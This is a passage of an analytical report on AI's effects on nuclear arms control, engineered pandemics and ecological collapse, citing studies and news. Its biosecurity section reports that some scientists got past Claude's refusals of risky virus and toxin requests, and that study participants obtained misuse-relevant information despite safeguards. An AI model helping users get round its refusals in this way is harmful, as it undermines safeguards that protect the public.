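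Using AI to improve monitoring could also affect whether states consent to arms control. For decades the United States insisted on on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. Satellites let the United States drop that demand, and President Lyndon Johnson told Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that it was prepared to rely as far as possible on them and other national technical means. The Arms Control Association thinks this was probably a key factor in the Soviet decision to begin the SALT negotiations in 1969.

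Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to show a state is complying often reveals so much that it threatens the state's security. They say this trade-off undermined arms control among the great powers between the world wars, between the superpowers in the Cold War, and with Iraq after 1991. On this view, AI makes more agreements possible if it helps inspectors detect more cheating without exposing more secrets, or detect as much cheating while exposing fewer. If it helps them detect more cheating but also exposes more secrets, the inspected state may still refuse an agreement.

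In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the difficulty also depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how closely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Missile silos are easy to recognise and are separate from most other military and civilian activity. Enrichment plants for reactors and for bombs look much alike, so inspectors need more access and may see more than the host wants to show. A classifier that could tell the plants apart from outside would reduce the access inspectors need.

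Experience with inspections can also make states more willing to accept them. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* credits decades of such experience for the more intrusive checks that the United States and Russia accepted under New START.

Better monitoring helps governments that want a limit but can't agree on how to check compliance. How to check compliance is only a small part of the present dispute, however. Satellite inspection would address Putin's 2023 complaint about American inspectors visiting Russian nuclear sites, but not Russia's demand that a new agreement cover everything affecting strategic stability, or the question of who should join.

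### Data that could guide an attack

The trade-off is sharpest for weapons that rely on concealment, because a picture that proves how many mobile launchers a state has also shows where they are. The pictures could also help an attacker train AI to recognise the launchers. Attackers usually have too few labelled pictures to do this, and a treaty that required every launcher to display a code to passing satellites would supply thousands.

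A count of launchers is still useful after a week, while a launcher's position goes out of date in hours. Morić and Korda would therefore let crews remove or cover the markings when launchers leave on patrol, so that satellites would count them only at their bases, whose locations rivals already know. Launchers could also carry a marking for their base instead of individual codes, which would allow counting without letting anyone follow a particular vehicle.

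A host state could also give the inspecting state an encrypted list of where its launchers were on a certain day. The inspecting state would pick a few entries, and the host would unlock only those. The host could not alter the list after handing it over, and the inspecting state would not learn the other locations. For warheads, a treaty could count a fixed number for each type of missile, as New START did for bombers, so that inspectors would not have to check how many each missile carried.

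Such designs work best for large arsenals. A state with 20 launchers may not want to confirm even the total, because a rival would then know how many it had to destroy. These designs also don't restrict the rival's own spy satellites.

### Monitoring without a treaty

Much of this monitoring continues without a treaty in force. The test-ban network detected all six North Korean tests, and the CTBTO makes its data available to every signatory, so no single government controls the evidence. Over two months in 2021, independent analysts using satellite images revealed hundreds of new missile silos in northern China. Commercial images also let a government publish evidence without showing how good its own satellites are.

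Without a treaty, states have no agreed rule by which to judge what they detect and no forum in which to ask about it. If radar shows that lorries have left a warhead store, nobody can call it a violation, send an inspector or put the matter to a joint commission. Even under a treaty, as SIPRI pointed out during the Cold War, satellite photographs and seismic records can at best help identify suspicious activity, and deciding that it is a violation is far more subjective and political. When there is no treaty, better detection may give planners more unexplained events to assume the worst about.

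AI can still rule out the worst assumptions about silos, bombers and sizeable nuclear tests, because these are hard to hide. It is much less useful for checking warheads on existing missiles, where Russia and the United States could now expand fastest. The two countries could make those warheads easier to check by opening a few missiles for each other's satellites to inspect. Morić and Korda's scheme for doing this could also work informally, without a treaty.

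### Negotiation and crisis messages

Language models might help negotiators translate drafts, search records of earlier talks and look for loopholes. Small delegations would probably gain most because they have the fewest experts. There is little evidence yet on how well this works, but the "none of the above" check by Jensen and colleagues suggests that a negotiator who consults a model should ask it for counter-offers rather than a verdict.

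Machine translation could save minutes when leaders communicate in a crisis, though one mistranslated threat could do more harm than a slower translation. AI can also imitate a leader's voice. The best protection against this is a secure line with codes that prove who sent a message, which doesn't require AI.

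## Engineered pandemics and AI's help to attackers and defenders

Nuclear arms control is losing limits and checks it once had, while the ban on biological weapons never had a way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It has 189 member countries but no independent inspection body, according to Prior (2026) in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years.

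Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would be hard to inspect because vaccine and weapons laboratories use much the same equipment, and counting vials would prove little because microbes multiply. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a working group of member states that covers seven topics, including compliance and verification. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a review conference in 2027. Delegates had made progress on a system for reviewing new science but remained divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology.

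The case against AI relies partly on the weakening of agreements and institutions. Almost no inspection exists to prevent engineered pandemics, so if AI raises the risk, the decline of arms control is not the reason. The institutions that are weakening are the ones that respond to disease. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) lists cuts to American health research, disease monitoring and work on treatments, along with falling trust in vaccines. A government could reverse those cuts without a rival's agreement. The claim that helpful uses of AI need agreements is therefore much weaker for pandemics than for nuclear weapons, where it is fairly strong.

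Deterrence is weaker here too. A state has good reason not to release a pathogen that would spread back to its own people, but a small group that wants mass death may not care, and nobody may be able to tell who released it.

### What AI did for 153 novices

Uplift from AI is easier to test in biology than in nuclear engineering because volunteers can practise on harmless materials. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

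Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who used the internet without AI (6.6%). Because so few people in either group finished, the trial is good evidence against a huge benefit from AI but poor evidence against a moderate one. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Subject experts and superforecasters had expected 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it to finish.

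Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an 85.5% chance that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They also assumed that these five tasks are a fair guide to others. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

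The benefit is much larger for biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit.

| What the study measured | Result with AI relative to without | 95% range |
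|---|---|---|
| Completing the core laboratory tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| The same, estimated from pooled data | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| Success on a typical laboratory task, estimated from pooled data | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |
| Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |

### Hands or bad advice?

The usual explanation for the gap is that novices lack tacit knowledge. The trial offers some support for this, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on attackers' inexperience for security, because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

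The models' advice was also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity research group SecureBio, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at the hands-on work. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used the wrong ones, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%.

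If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who caught the models' errors may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better, so the trial probably understates what a novice could do with AI now. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the size of the difference is unknown.

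Completing these tasks is also a long way from causing a pandemic. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did each step as a separate exercise.

### Attackers who already have skills

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) separates lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states. Lone actors gain information and help with problems but still have to do the physical work. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, though a small improvement may matter more in their hands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 3 in 100,000 and a skilled team's from 1% to 1.2%. The novice's relative gain is far larger, but it would take 100 such novices to add as much danger as one team.

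Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, similarly says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI amplifies existing expertise. Known cases fit this fairly well. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five attempts by researchers to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, all the users were scientists outside the United States, and the company banned their accounts. Some got around the restrictions after Claude refused their first requests. Their intentions are less clear, because legitimate laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics.

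AI agents that act with little supervision might also do something dangerous while pursuing a harmless goal. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* takes this possibility seriously but finds no public evidence that an agent has ever started a biological-weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

### What developers' thresholds mean

AI companies define levels of biological capability at which they add safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. In July OpenAI also took a precautionary approach and classed its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A company may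 therefore treat a threshold as reached only because its tests can no longer show that the model is safe.

Newer tests haven't removed that doubt, although the tenfold errors in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest that beginners still can't rely on such models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3, which was already available. The comparison helps in deciding whether to release Beam, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. The trial also involved no laboratory work, though Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

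Outsiders can check some of this. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in what it calls the first external review of its kind (listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*). How well the safeguards work is less certain. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards. A company also can't ban the users of an open-weight model.

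### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, or make it themselves on benchtop machines. A supplier that checks the customer and compares the order with known dangerous sequences can stop some attackers, whatever advice they got from an AI model. This makes screening a good candidate for differential technological development, particularly because it interferes little with ordinary research.

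DNA screening has been slow to arrive. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Companies were developing voluntary screening software by the mid-2000s. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening tools, and suppliers must report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

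The policy takes full effect in October 2027, about 25 years after the poliovirus experiment, whereas the models stopped making several of the mistakes in the novice trial within about a year. The rules also leave out privately funded laboratories and most of the world. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins and Drew Endy of Stanford both support screening, but Gronvall worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, and Endy doubts that NIST will get enough money for the job.

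There is more agreement on DNA synthesis screening than on nuclear arms control. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter asking for a law. A universal rule would help responsible suppliers, which currently have to compete with firms that skip the checks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign firms want access to the American market.

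### Outbreaks and vaccines

AI can look for early signs of an outbreak in news reports, hospital records or genetic samples. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated system that scans online news, flagged the first reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, at about the same time as human editors at another service. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about a seventh of the size. But an alert helps only if health officials act on it, and COVID-19 spread around the world despite these early alerts.

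More recent tools analyse the germ itself. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Even if the company is right about its own product, someone has to collect and sequence the samples. The software could be running on existing equipment within days, but a network of clinics and laboratories takes years to build, and the United States has been closing some of its disease-monitoring programmes.

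AI's record in designing biological molecules is better. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped drug research and won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but the same ability could help someone design a harmful virus.

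Using AI to design vaccines faster may not make them available much sooner. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine without today's AI, within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, and AI would have to shorten those stages to make a large difference.

Suppose a vaccine takes only 100 days and an outbreak starts with 100 cases. If cases double every five days, there could be about 100 million by the time the vaccine is ready. If masks, testing and isolation slow the doubling time to 20 days, there would be about 3,200. So a fast vaccine helps far more in a country that can slow the disease while it waits. The United Kingdom is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more. The lab is meant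 to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

### Who is ahead

Over the next few years, AI will probably help attackers a little more than defenders, but the evidence for this is weak. AI models' advice is improving quickly and reaches users at once, while DNA screening is incomplete and vaccines need months of trials and production. However, AI did not clearly help novices in the only large laboratory trial, and no public evidence links AI to a successful biological attack.

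AI could help defenders more than attackers over a longer period. Governments can adopt most of these protections without a rival's agreement. Better vaccines and monitoring would also reduce deaths in natural pandemics, and that reduction counts towards AI's net effect.

A laboratory trial with current models would be the most informative next step. It would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. If AI gave novices little or no benefit, the case that it favours attackers would depend mainly on whether it helps skilled teams, which would need a separate trial. If novices with AI did several times better than those without it, the case would be much stronger. For defenders, the most persuasive result would be a full rehearsal in which AI helped to develop, test and mass-produce a vaccine against a new virus in a few weeks.

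## Whether AI speeds or slows ecological collapse

Ecological collapse would probably have no clear starting date and unfold more slowly than a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, either of which could kill most of its victims within a few years. An ecosystem collapses when it loses the functions that kept it going, such as the breeding of its main species, and doesn't recover for decades or longer. A standard example is the cod fishery off Newfoundland, which Canada closed in 1992 after years of overfishing. Collapses would be a catastrophic risk only if they hit so many regions at once that food and water ran short for a large share of humanity.

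Climate change is only one cause of ecological collapse. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, ranked it third among the causes of damage to nature, behind changes in land and sea use and the direct exploitation of wild species. A country can cut its carbon emissions while still clearing its forests. Local damage can also occur without bringing collapse noticeably closer, as when a data centre pollutes the air in one town.

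There is good evidence for local and regional thresholds. Shallow lakes can switch from clear to murky, and David Armstrong McKay and colleagues concluded in 2022 that warming beyond 1.5°C would probably kill off most tropical coral reefs. The evidence for a global threshold is much weaker. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues warned in 2012 that the whole biosphere might be approaching one. Barry Brook and colleagues replied a year later that ecosystems on different continents are too weakly connected and respond too differently to tip together. In 2020, Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues searched the results of more than 4,000 field experiments and rarely found thresholds, though noise in the data could have hidden some.

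The planetary boundaries are cautious limits on nine kinds of pressure on the Earth, set at levels where risk starts to rise. A 2023 update found that humanity had crossed six of them. Crossing one doesn't mean that collapse has begun, though people often cite the boundaries as evidence of a global threshold. AI's effect is roughly proportional to the damage it adds or prevents unless such a threshold exists, in which case small increases or decreases in damage could matter much more.

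### Electricity and emissions

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, or about 3% of world demand. The 2025 figure is 1.7% of the world total in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are limiting growth for now, so the agency thinks demand is more likely to exceed its projections after 2030 than before.

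AI accounts for only part of this. The agency expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the agency also expects them to cause about 75% of the total increase. These figures imply that AI-focused centres used roughly 175 TWh in 2025, a little over a third of the total. This only approximates AI's share, because ordinary data centres run some AI and AI-focused ones do some other work.

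Multiplying electricity use by the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity gives total emissions. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) puts the world average at 435 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2025, or 435,000 tonnes per TWh, and forecasts 360 grams per kilowatt-hour for 2030.

- All data centres in 2025: 485 × 435,000 = 211 million tonnes.
- AI-focused centres in 2025: 175 × 435,000 = 76 million tonnes.
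- All data centres in 2030: 950 × 360,000 = 342 million tonnes.

Burning fuel emits about 35 billion tonnes a year worldwide, so data centres cause about 0.6% of that and AI-focused centres about 0.2%. The agency's newer projection of 1,000 TWh for 2030 would give 360 million tonnes, 71% more than in 2025. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports a similar increase of 70%. None of these figures includes emissions from making the chips or running backup generators.

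Emissions from electricity vary widely around the world average. Generating a kilowatt-hour caused 170 grams of emissions in the European Union in 2025, 530 in China and 695 in India. According to the United Nations University (UNU), Google ran its northern European data centres on renewable energy more than 90% of the time in 2022, but its Asian ones less than 20%.

Data centres' electricity could also get dirtier. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* reports that American developers plan about 180 gigawatts of gas plants for data centres. If all of these plants were built and ran 60% of the time, emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about 380 million tonnes a year, more than all the world's data centres are projected to emit in 2030. But many announced projects never get built. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site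 gas plants worldwide by 2030, which would emit at most about 57 million tonnes a year on the same assumptions.

### Water and air nearby

The IEA's 2025 report on AI put data centres' water consumption at around 560 billion litres a year, including water used to produce their electricity. That is about 0.01% of the fresh water people take from rivers, lakes and wells. But water shortages are local. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the municipal supply in 2021.

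Air pollution is local too. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus data centre for months before it had an air permit, near neighbourhoods with already polluted air. These local harms are good reasons to regulate where companies build and what equipment they use, but they add very little to the risk of a global collapse.

### What the savings estimates assume

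*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest peer-reviewed estimate of AI's benefits. It calculates that by 2035 AI could cut emissions by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases.

They first rate each clean technology from −2 to 2 on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility. They combine the ratings into a maturity score, then convert the score into a market share using an S-shaped curve based on how similar technologies have spread. They then judge how far AI would improve the ratings by 2035 and compare the market shares with and without that improvement. For power and shared transport, they also estimate efficiency gains directly.

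| Sector | What AI is assumed to do by 2035 | Saving, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Raise the output of existing wind and solar capacity by up to 20% | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Raise alternative proteins' market share from 8–14% to 18–50% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Increase vehicle sharing and sales of electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

Food accounts for almost all of the difference between 3.2 and 5.4. The most optimistic case assumes that AI will make alternative proteins as cheap as every kind of meat and dairy they replace. American retail sales of plant-based meat, which have been falling since about 2021, don't support that assumption.

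The power estimate is doubtful for a different reason. Software raises the output of wind and solar farms mostly by reducing the electricity they waste when the grid can't take it. Most large markets waste less than a tenth of their wind and solar output this way. Better siting and turbine control could add some output, but a 20% gain everywhere looks very high. Stern and colleagues also mention that Google DeepMind increased the value of wind energy by 20%, but that figure refers to the price the electricity could fetch, not the amount produced.

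A more cautious estimate, which gives AI no credit for alternative proteins and assumes a 5% gain in wind and solar output, would total about 1 billion tonnes. Stern and colleagues criticise earlier estimates by Microsoft with PwC and Google with BCG because AI suppliers produced them and did not disclose the full method, but Stern and colleagues' own data are not open either.

The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that widespread adoption of existing AI applications would cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, without any scientific breakthroughs. These applications include heating and cooling controls that save around 10% of a building's energy and driving aids that save 5% to 10% of a vehicle's. But the agency sees "no momentum" that would ensure widespread adoption, and says the total effect could be marginal without better data, skills and digital equipment.

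Both estimates are of potential savings, and measured savings are much smaller. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues reported that an AI controller had cut the energy used for cooling by 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. In 2023 Google and American Airlines used AI forecasts to choose altitudes for 70 test flights and cut their contrails, the heat-trapping clouds that aircraft leave, by 54%. These trials show that the tools can work, though the companies running them had reason to choose favourable conditions.

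Methane is a harder test because somebody has to act on what the software finds. The UN Environment Programme uses satellites and AI to detect large leaks from oil and gas sites, then alerts governments and companies. By its count, they responded to about 1% of its alerts in 2024 and 12% in 2025, even though stopping a leak can pay for itself.

### Both sides on one scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The table applies that ratio to 50 years of emissions or savings at the 2035 rate. It treats other gases as carbon dioxide, so the warming figures for Stern and colleagues' savings are especially rough.

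| Effect in 2035 | Million tonnes a year | Effect on temperature after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, IEA central projection | +350 | +0.01°C |
| Data centres, IEA rapid growth | +500 | +0.01°C |
| Data centres, Stern and colleagues | +400 to +1,600 | +0.01 to +0.04°C |
| Savings, IEA | −1,400 | −0.03°C |
| Savings, Stern and colleagues | −3,200 to −5,400 | −0.07 to −0.12°C |

To offset the emissions of all data centres, the world would have to achieve a quarter of the potential savings on the IEA's figures, or half on Stern and colleagues' least favourable figures.

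AI accounts for only part of the emissions from data centres, because a world without AI would still have data centres for email, films and banking. It also accounts for only part of the savings, because that world would still have thermostats and route planners that run on older software. Many of the useful AI tools are small programs that need very little computing power, so a country could have most of the savings without most of the growth in data centres.

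Either way, AI's direct effects are small compared with those of energy policy. According to Down To Earth's *COP31*, the IEA expects about 2.9°C of warming by 2100 under policies in force and about 2.5°C under governments' stated policies. That gap is about 40 times the warming from data centres in the agency's central projection.

Measured emissions don't support the claim by Christopher Wright of the University of Sydney, reported in Common Dreams, that the data-centre boom is the "nail in the coffin for the planet's life support systems". A better argument for concern is that new gas plants may run for 30 years or more, long after the AI companies that ordered them stop needing them. In RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, the IEA's Cozzi and Martinos say that people have overstated both the fear that AI will greatly accelerate climate change and the hope that it will solve the problem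 alone.

### Rebound, oil and faster growth

Direct savings can disappear when lower costs lead people to use more energy, which economists call the rebound effect. If AI makes heating 10% more efficient but people heat their homes 3% more, energy use falls by 7.3% instead of 10%. If they heat 11% more, the saving is almost gone. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2021 and concluded that rebound across a whole economy may cancel more than half of the expected savings from energy efficiency. If the world adopted half of the IEA's AI applications and lost half of the savings to rebound, 350 million tonnes of savings would remain, enough to offset data centres' emissions in the agency's central projection.

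AI's own electricity use shows how demand can grow faster than efficiency. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, according to the IEA, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. At that rate, the centres did at least 15 times as much work as the year before, measured in tasks of equal difficulty. Demand grew partly because computing became cheaper and partly because the models became more useful. Generating a video, or having a model reason at length, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

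A similar effect could occur in transport. Self-driving cars might use fuel more efficiently but draw passengers away from buses and trains. Ride-hailing services already use software to match drivers with passengers. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated in 2020 that an average American ride-hailing trip caused 69% more climate pollution than the trips it replaced, partly because drivers travel without passengers between rides. This is a problem for Stern and colleagues' estimate, because most of its transport saving comes from shared vehicles.

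Oil and gas companies use AI to interpret underground surveys, steer drills and predict when pumps will fail. In 2019 ExxonMobil and Microsoft said their partnership in the Permian Basin, the largest American oilfield, could add as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. The companies were promoting the deal, and their forecast covered other digital tools as well as AI. Burning that much oil would release about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, though some of the extra oil would replace oil from elsewhere.

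Even a few such gains would matter, though. Burning an extra 1.3 million barrels a day, about 1.3% of world oil consumption, releases as much carbon dioxide as all data centres did in 2025. If half of the extra production displaced other oil, AI would have to increase production by about 2.6% to add that much carbon dioxide. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI has increased production, so this could be one of its largest effects on the climate or one of its smaller ones.

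Faster economic growth could matter more than any of these. The IEA estimates that an AI boost to growth would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. If emissions rose in proportion, they would be about 350 to 1,400 million tonnes higher that year. The low end is close to the agency's projection for data-centre emissions, and the high end is close to its estimate of potential savings. The real increase would probably be smaller, because most of the extra growth would be in services and rich countries, which use less energy per dollar of output.

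The same source estimates that known AI applications could by 2035 save 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use. If the world achieved the full saving, AI would change energy demand by between −2% and +1%. If it achieved a third, the range would be zero to +3%. Growth might also pay for cleaner energy, but on these figures it is uncertain whether AI would help or harm the climate, and the outcome depends more on growth and energy policy than on data centres' electricity use.

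### Species and forests

Biodiversity needs separate treatment because carbon figures don't measure its largest threats, such as farming and fishing. AI's clearest contribution to biodiversity is in monitoring wildlife. Mohammad Sadegh Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained a neural network on 3.2 million photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti. They reported in 2018 that it could label 99.3% of the images as accurately as volunteers did, saving more than 17,000 hours of work. Sara Beery and colleagues found the same year that such networks make many more mistakes at camera sites missing from their training data, a weakness that seismic classifiers share.

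Fernando Paolo and colleagues used AI to compare satellite images of the ocean with the positions that ships broadcast, and reported in 2024 that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Many of those vessels were fishing legally, but inspectors now have a better idea of where to look for illegal fishing.

The best evidence on whether better detection leads to less destruction comes from forests. Fanny Moffette and colleagues studied a free service that automatically detects tree loss in satellite images and alerts its subscribers. In 2021 they reported that subscriptions had reduced the chance of deforestation in African countries by 18% compared with the average for 2011 to 2016. They found no clear effect in South America or Asia.

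Tara Slough and colleagues ran a randomised trial in indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, giving some of them satellite alerts, along with training and payments for members who went to check the alerts. Tree loss fell by about half in the first year and by about a fifth in the second. The trial is strong evidence for the combination, but it can't show how much the alerts would have achieved without people paid to act on them.

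Brazil has had near-real-time satellite alerts for the Amazon since 2004, and human analysts do much of the interpretation. President Jair Bolsonaro weakened enforcement after taking office in 2019, and forest clearing reached about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021, the most in 15 years. His successor restored enforcement, and clearing fell to about 5,800 square kilometres by 2025. Rainfall and farm prices also affect clearing, but the alerts were available throughout and evidently could not prevent the increase.

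### Whose goals AI serves

Cases like Brazil's support a common view that AI speeds up whatever its users already want to do. Fatih Birol, the IEA's head, says in its *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* that AI is a tool and "it is up to us" how to use it. Lynn Kaack and colleagues made a more detailed argument in 2022, separating the emissions from computing, the immediate effects of each application, and wider changes in the economy. They pointed out that AI can help extract fossil fuels as well as replace them. Stern and colleagues think leaving AI to the market is risky. Systemiq, the consultancy where several of them work, announced their study with a warning that companies may have only weak commercial reasons to develop the socially useful applications.

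Investment so far fits this view. RiEnergia reports that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies focused on AI, while the IEA says the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres. The fishing industry also uses better detection, with tuna fleets relying on drifting sonar buoys, and increasingly on software that interprets the signals, to decide where to cast their nets.

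But AI's environmental effects don't depend only on its users' goals. A data centre needs electricity whether its customers are protecting a forest or selling advertisements, and nobody intends to cause a rebound. AI could also make the less damaging choice cheaper. If it helped chemists find a much cheaper battery, drivers who don't care about the climate would buy electric cars to save money.

Discovering materials for clean energy could be AI's largest benefit to the environment, but it is also the benefit with the least evidence. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME program had predicted more than 2 million new crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar cells. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Newer models may do better, but a promising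 material must still pass years of testing and be cheap to manufacture before it replaces any fuel.
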